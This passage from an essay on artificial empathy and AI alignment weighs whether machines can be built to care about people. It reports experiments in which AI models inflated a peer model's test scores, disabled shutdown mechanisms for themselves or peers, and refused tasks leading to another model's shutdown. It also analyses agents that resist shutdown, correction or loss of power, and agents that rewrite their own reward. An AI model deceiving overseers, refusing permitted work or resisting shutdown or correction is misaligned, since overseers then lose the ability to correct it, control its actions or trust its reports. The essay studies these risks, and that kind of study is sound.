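The calculation assumes that the value of a good grows with the logarithm of its amount, which makes the exchange rates sensitive to small errors. In an invented example where the value of helping *N* strangers is ln *N* and the value of helping one AI is 2.3, the AI counts for as much as 10 strangers, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If the estimate for the AI were 3.0, it would count for as much as 20. The figures also come from choices in which the model gave up nothing and helped nobody.

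*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked the values behind ten models' choices in dilemmas. On average, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when an action affected humans than when it affected other AIs, and privacy ranked 5.9 places higher. In more capable models, the rankings for humans and AIs were more alike. The rankings alone can't show whether those models are extending to AIs the consideration they give to humans or giving humans no special place.

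Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports an experiment at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which researchers gave seven models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done faithfully. All seven sometimes protected the other model without being asked, for example by inflating its test scores. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a good history with the other model. The models also protected those they had clashed with, though less often. This pattern resembles the effect of familiarity in rats and people, but a model could have learned it from stories about loyalty.

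Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know why the models did this and had not yet tested whether they would do the same to save a human employee's job. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that the models prefer AIs to people. The researchers suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" as a possible explanation (Fortune, 2026). If that is right, the models may protect people too, but they would still be willing to deceive the people in charge when obeying would harm someone, and they would decide for themselves whose harm counts.

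### An agent that can itself be harmed

Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in 2023 that existing approaches to artificial empathy teach machines to recognise feelings or act out sympathy without feeling anything, which encourages behaviour like a sociopath's. They concluded that to protect human welfare, an AI must be fully empathic and also vulnerable, so that it has something to lose.

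The proposal builds on earlier work by the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Kingson Man, who later tested homeostatic coupling with Yoshida. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they suggested giving robots feelings by building them to sense danger to their own existence. Each robot would try to keep internal variables representing its health in balance. Empathy would then extend this concern to others. Damasio says in Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that the AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

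The argument is strongest as an explanation of how an agent could understand others, because its own needs can help it recognize theirs. But vulnerability is not enough to produce care. People with psychopathy can be hurt, and many of them still don't mind hurting others. Vulnerability may not be necessary either, if designers can reward an agent directly for other people's welfare.

A post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns (2019) objects to Man and Damasio's idea on the grounds that AI seemed less dangerous because it had no survival instinct. Man and Damasio's answer was to add empathy. Whether empathy is enough depends on how much weight the agent gives people's needs. Suppose switching an agent off raises its own need by 3 and lowers a person's by 4. With the coupling weight of 0.5 that Yoshida and Man used, the agent counts a benefit of 2 to the person against a harm of 3 to itself, so it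 resists. It would accept only at a weight above 0.75, whereas an agent that lost nothing by being off would accept at any weight above zero.

A designer could leave shutdown out of the variables for the robot's health, so that overheating counted as damage but being off did not. This would help, although even an agent without needs can have a reason to stay on if it can't help anyone while it is off. The Berkeley experiment provides weak evidence of this. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when it knew of another model and in 1 per cent when it didn't, and that Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner".

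Damasio's version also requires the designer to already have a way to tell good actions from bad ones, because in Crable's description, undesired actions would upset the balance of the AI's health variables and good actions would restore it. An agent that could make that judgement reliably would have less need for artificial pain.

### Further learning, power and self-change

Concern that is initially directed at people may not stay directed at them. Learning removes spillover when no reward supports it, while a reward for human welfare reinforces the concern as long as someone maintains that reward. But developers often retrain their systems for other purposes, and narrow retraining can have wide effects. Roshni Lulla, a psychology researcher at the University of Southern California, told Crable that giving a model a few wrong answers to trivia questions can make it start talking about killing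 humans. She also finds it easy to prompt models into antisocial personalities, whereas strongly prosocial prompts leave them "just kind of neutral". These are remarks in a university news article, not measured results, but they suggest that unrelated training may remove a model's apparent goodwill.

An agent that gained power might care less about people even if nobody changed its reward function. In Byrnes's rough formula, an agent that relied on its operator might respond to her pain as strongly as the close friend did, with a reward of −7.2. Once the agent no longer needed her, her importance would fall, and the reward might shrink to −0.4, which was too weak to make the visitor fetch cold water. A faithful copy of the human circuit would therefore care least about people when it had the most power over them. This is a good reason not to copy the circuit faithfully, and engineers could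 avoid the problem by making importance a constant.

There is also an optimistic argument that if an agent wants people to do well for their own sake, more power only gives it more ways to help. Some human decency depends on fear of punishment, which an agent beyond anyone's reach would not have, but caring about people for their own sake does not require that fear. The many rulers who abused their power are weak evidence against this argument, because ruthless people are more likely to seek and win power.

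How people treat other species may be a better guide, since almost everyone takes part. People feel sympathy for animals, pass laws against cruelty and spend money to save whales. They also raise and kill billions of farm animals every year. An agent that treated us this way would feel real sympathy for us but would often put its own wants first.

A capable agent might also be able to rewrite its own reward function. Whether it would remove its concern for people depends on how it evaluates the change. Suppose its reward is the number of healthy people in a village of ten. If it leaves the function alone, it expects to keep eight healthy. If it rewrites the function to return 100 whatever happens, it will stop helping, and only five will be healthy.

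| How the agent judges its options | Leave the function alone | Rewrite it to return 100 |
|---|---|---|
| By its present reward function | 8 | 5 |
| By the reward it would receive afterwards | 8 | 100 |

An agent that judges by its present function will protect its concern for the villagers, much as the technician who rearranged the rota would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to the woman's burns. An agent that judges by future reward will take the 100. Byrnes's account of desire favours the first outcome, because it holds that people come to want the things that bring reward as well as the reward itself. But people also take drugs that they know will change what they want, and an agent whose sympathy is unpleasant would have a reason to do something similar by deleting the unpleasant signal, which would amount to looking away permanently.

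Even an agent that protects its concern can be dangerous if the concern is wrong. For example, if its detector leaves out people who communicate only through an interpreter, the agent will judge a proposed correction without counting those people, and may see no benefit in making the change. It might resist the correction if it expected the people it does recognise to get less help as a result. Designers therefore want concern that withstands accidents and temptation but that people can still correct, and none of the theories of empathy explains how to combine the two.

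### Writing human welfare into the goal

One response to these difficulties is to leave out empathy and specify concern for human welfare directly. The designer could state that every human counts, regardless of their appearance or how little the agent has to do with them. The agent could add up benefits to many people, which is hard to do by feeling, and it would have no distress to escape and no needs that compete with ours. This would be close to Bloom's rational compassion, without the human tendency to avoid it.

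An early attempt gave a robot an explicit moral rule. Its developers wrote in Scientific American that they believed it was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to decide what to do. They argued that nobody could anticipate every decision a robot might face, and that forbidding every questionable action would make robots much less useful. A general principle can cover cases that nobody listed, but someone has to choose the principle. Scheutz and Malle (2017) point out in *Moral Robots* that philosophers still don't agree on which ethical theory is correct. They also consider building in legal principles or a humanlike moral competence.

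A designer may not need to settle moral philosophy to make a machine that avoids burning people. The harder problem is defining "human" and "welfare" in terms the machine can detect. A capable agent could exploit any errors in that detection, as it could with Sympathy Reward, so empathy has no advantage over direct specification here.

Written instructions avoid some of this, because a language model already has a rich concept of a human being. But they don't fully determine whom the model will protect. Anthropic trains Claude on a long document, which it calls a constitution, that tells the model not to help with actions that would harm others. Kahn thinks "others" seems to mean humans there. In the Berkeley experiment, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown, calling them harmful and unethical. The constitution also says Anthropic will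 try to preserve the weights of its retired models, so Claude may have had another reason to think deletion was bad. Either way, the model applied a principle to cases that its wording did not clearly cover.

The case for keeping some empathy is that no specification describes everything that can go wrong in a person's life. The woman's missed recital is unlikely to appear on any list of harms, but someone who understood her would know that it mattered. This argument supports cognitive empathy, which an agent could use to work out what is good for people while its reward function set that good as its goal. The agent would not need to resemble humans or share their feelings. It would still need a reward function that responds to how people are really doing, and a learned understanding of people that stays accurate when the agent has great influence over what they say and want.
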